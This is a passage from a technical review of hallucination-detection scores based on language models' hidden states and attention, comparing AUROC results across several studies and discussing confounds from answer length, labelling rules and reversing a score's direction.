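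On the smallest errors, with the topics pooled, normalisation raised the Hidden Score's AUROC from 0.56 to 0.96 and the Attention Score's from 0.55 to 0.89. Both new values are higher than either score achieved on any single topic without normalisation, so normalisation must also remove differences between questions on the same topic.

This test favours the method because the altered versions of a wrong answer often include the right one. They always do for small counting errors, which are off by exactly 1, and they do for about three fifths of small date errors and a third of small product errors. If the right answer scores lower than the original wrong answer, and the other five altered versions score the same as the original, the normalised score is 0.45 instead of zero. This moves the scores of wrong answers slightly further from those of correct ones.

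Normalisation also loses some of the original scores' advantages. The user has to know which tokens contain the answer, and the model has to process seven versions instead of one. A program could reuse the computation for all tokens before the number, so the extra computation might be modest for a short answer near the end. Yeats and colleagues suggest that another language model could locate the answer in ordinary text. Choosing the alterations would be harder there, because a person's name can't be changed by adding 5, and a poor substitute might be easy to detect for reasons unrelated to truth.

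The experiment did not include a baseline using output probabilities, which would help show how much the internal states contribute. The same seven passes also give the model's probability for each number, so a detector could check whether the original is more probable than its neighbours.

### Studies that treat low scores as a warning

*Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations in Reasoning Large Language Models* interprets both log-determinant scores in the opposite direction, taking low values as the sign of hallucination. It examines models that write a long chain of reasoning before answering questions about the technical documents that specify internet protocols.

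Its results give little support to either direction. With a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model, the attention measure had an AUROC of 0.46 ± 0.07 and the hidden-state measure had 0.50 ± 0.05. The paper is also inconsistent about the hidden-state measure, because its results table links sparse spectral patterns to factual coherence, which would make a high score the warning sign. Semantic entropy, which compares the meanings of several sampled answers, reached 0.85 on the same task but took days to run.

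Two other measures of hidden states also have opposite interpretations, and both have better results. *D-Score* treats a high count of strong directions in the hidden states as a sign of hallucination, on the reasoning that a model processing a false claim may represent both the claim and evidence against it. The paper proves that the count rises by at least *q* if the conflicting evidence adds *q* sufficiently strong directions, all perpendicular to the existing ones. Whether false claims add such directions is an empirical question.

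On FAVA-Annotation, the main dataset in the original tests, the count had AUROCs of 0.63 to 0.67 with three models, compared with 0.57 to 0.58 for the Hidden Score. On summaries from RAGTruth, the count had 0.57 to 0.62 and the Hidden Score 0.52 to 0.55. These results come from the best layer, and the user also has to choose the size below which a direction is not counted. The comparison leaves out the Attention Score, which reached 0.68 to 0.72 on FAVA-Annotation with the same three models.

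The paper also tests whether the count works better on errors that the model recognises when asked directly. Removing the hallucinated answers that Llama-3 failed to recognise raised the AUROC from 0.67 to 0.73, but the same step with Llama-2 did not change it. The Llama-3 result needs checking because the subset has 118 answers, although it should still contain nearly all of the 167 correct ones.

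*D2HScore* (Ding, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) instead associates hallucination with hidden states that are too similar. Its dispersion measure is the distance of each answer token's hidden state from the answer's average hidden state, averaged over tokens and layers. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, Llama-3.1-8B's wrong answers had lower dispersion than its correct ones, with an AUROC of 0.74. A second measure, the distance that the hidden states of important tokens move between layers, was also lower for wrong answers, with an AUROC of 0.76.

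The next table summarises these positions. AUROCs refer to each study's own data, so they are not directly comparable.

| Study | Sign of hallucination | Text | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sriramanan and colleagues | High Hidden Score or Attention Score | Passages by chat models | 0.57–0.72 |
| Yeats and colleagues | High Hidden Score or Attention Score | Template answers with large factual errors, by topic | 0.53–0.92 |
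| *Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations in Reasoning Large Language Models* | Low versions of both scores | Answers by a reasoning model | 0.46–0.50 |
| *D-Score* | Many strong directions | Passages and summaries | 0.57–0.67 |
| Ding and colleagues | Low dispersion | A model's own maths answers | 0.74 |

### Task, length or definition?

The last two rows could both be right because their measures are defined differently. Dispersion measures how far hidden states lie from their average, while the other measures depend on how many directions the states occupy. The table below compares two sets of three hidden states. A direction counts if its singular value is at least a tenth of the largest.

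| Hidden states | Dispersion | Hidden Score | Number of strong directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0, 0), (0, 2, 0), (0, 0, 2) | 1.63 | 1.39 | 3 |
| (5, 0, 0), (−5, 0.1, 0), (0, 0, 1) | 3.56 | −0.46 | 2 |

The first set occupies more directions and has a higher Hidden Score, but the second has more than twice the dispersion because two of its vectors lie far apart along nearly the same line. If hallucinated answers resembled the first set and correct answers resembled the second, low dispersion and a high direction count would both be signs of hallucination. The word "diffuse" is therefore too vague to determine which measure should rise.

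The audit of reasoning models uses the same self-weights as the original, so the disagreement about the Attention Score cannot come from its definition. It might come from output length, depending on which part of the output researchers score. In the audit, hallucinated responses to questions with true premises had longer reasoning chains than correct responses (1,409 tokens on average, compared with 1,029) but much shorter final answers (211, compared with 621). Under uniform attention, and ignoring the prompt, scoring only the chains would lower the Attention Score of hallucinated responses by about 0.3 relative to correct ones. Scoring only the final answers would raise it by about 1.1. Scoring both together would give the two groups almost the same score, because their total lengths are nearly equal.

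The task could matter too, because reasoning models repeat themselves when they are stuck. *Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations in Reasoning Large Language Models* reports an average of 9.3 reflections on earlier steps in hallucinated chains, compared with 4.4 in correct ones. Returning to the same claim should lower both log-determinant scores, as it did in the template experiment. A low score is therefore a plausible warning sign in long reasoning, though the AUROCs in that paper do not establish it.

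Errors in mathematics can move the scores in either direction. Wrong products in a template raised the Hidden Score, while wrong solutions to maths problems had low dispersion. A researcher creates the template error by changing one number and leaving everything before it intact, whereas a mistake in a model's own solution can change every later step, and the correct and incorrect solutions may differ in length and structure from the start.

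The dispersion results could also partly reflect unfinished answers. Ding and colleagues stop each answer at 1,024 tokens and count it as hallucinated if it doesn't exactly match the expected one. A reasoning model can easily reach that limit before giving its final answer. On a reading test with one such model, their combined score had an AUROC of 0.98, but the model's average confidence in its tokens alone reached 0.92. This would be unsurprising if many of the "hallucinated" answers were cut off. The explanation is less likely for Llama-3.1-8B on school maths, where solutions are usually shorter.

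The rule for labelling answers as correct can change a score's apparent performance even when the answers stay the same. *The Illusion of Progress* tested the Hidden Score, under the name LogDet, on two models' answers to three sets of questions. When GPT-4o-mini judged correctness, the AUROCs were between 0.51 and 0.61, which adds to the evidence that the score detects ordinary errors poorly. But on Mistral's trivia answers, the AUROC rose from 0.61 to 0.84 when the labels came from ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap with a reference answer.

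ROUGE-L penalises long answers. If the reference is "Paris" and the model gives a correct ten-word sentence containing "Paris", the ROUGE-L score is 0.18. The study labelled any answer scoring below 0.3 as a hallucination, so this correct answer would be mislabelled. A detection score that varies with answer length could therefore perform well under these labels without detecting factual errors.

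Measures based on several answers can also reverse. *HalluScan* (2026) found that semantic entropy was slightly lower for wrong answers than for correct ones in models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. These models tended to repeat common misconceptions when they were wrong but to phrase correct answers in varied ways. Two other detectors also pointed slightly the wrong way, though they barely separated wrong answers from correct ones. The study reversed all three scores before reporting its results, so each reported AUROC is 1 minus the original value.

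Reversing a score is reasonable if researchers choose the direction on one set of answers and test it on another. If they use the same answers for both, even an uninformative score will seem to work slightly better than chance. On the main dataset in the original tests, choosing the best of 32 independent, uninformative layers would give an expected AUROC of about 0.565, and choosing the direction as well would raise it to about 0.574. That increase is small, and the more serious risk is that the chosen direction will be wrong for a different kind of error.
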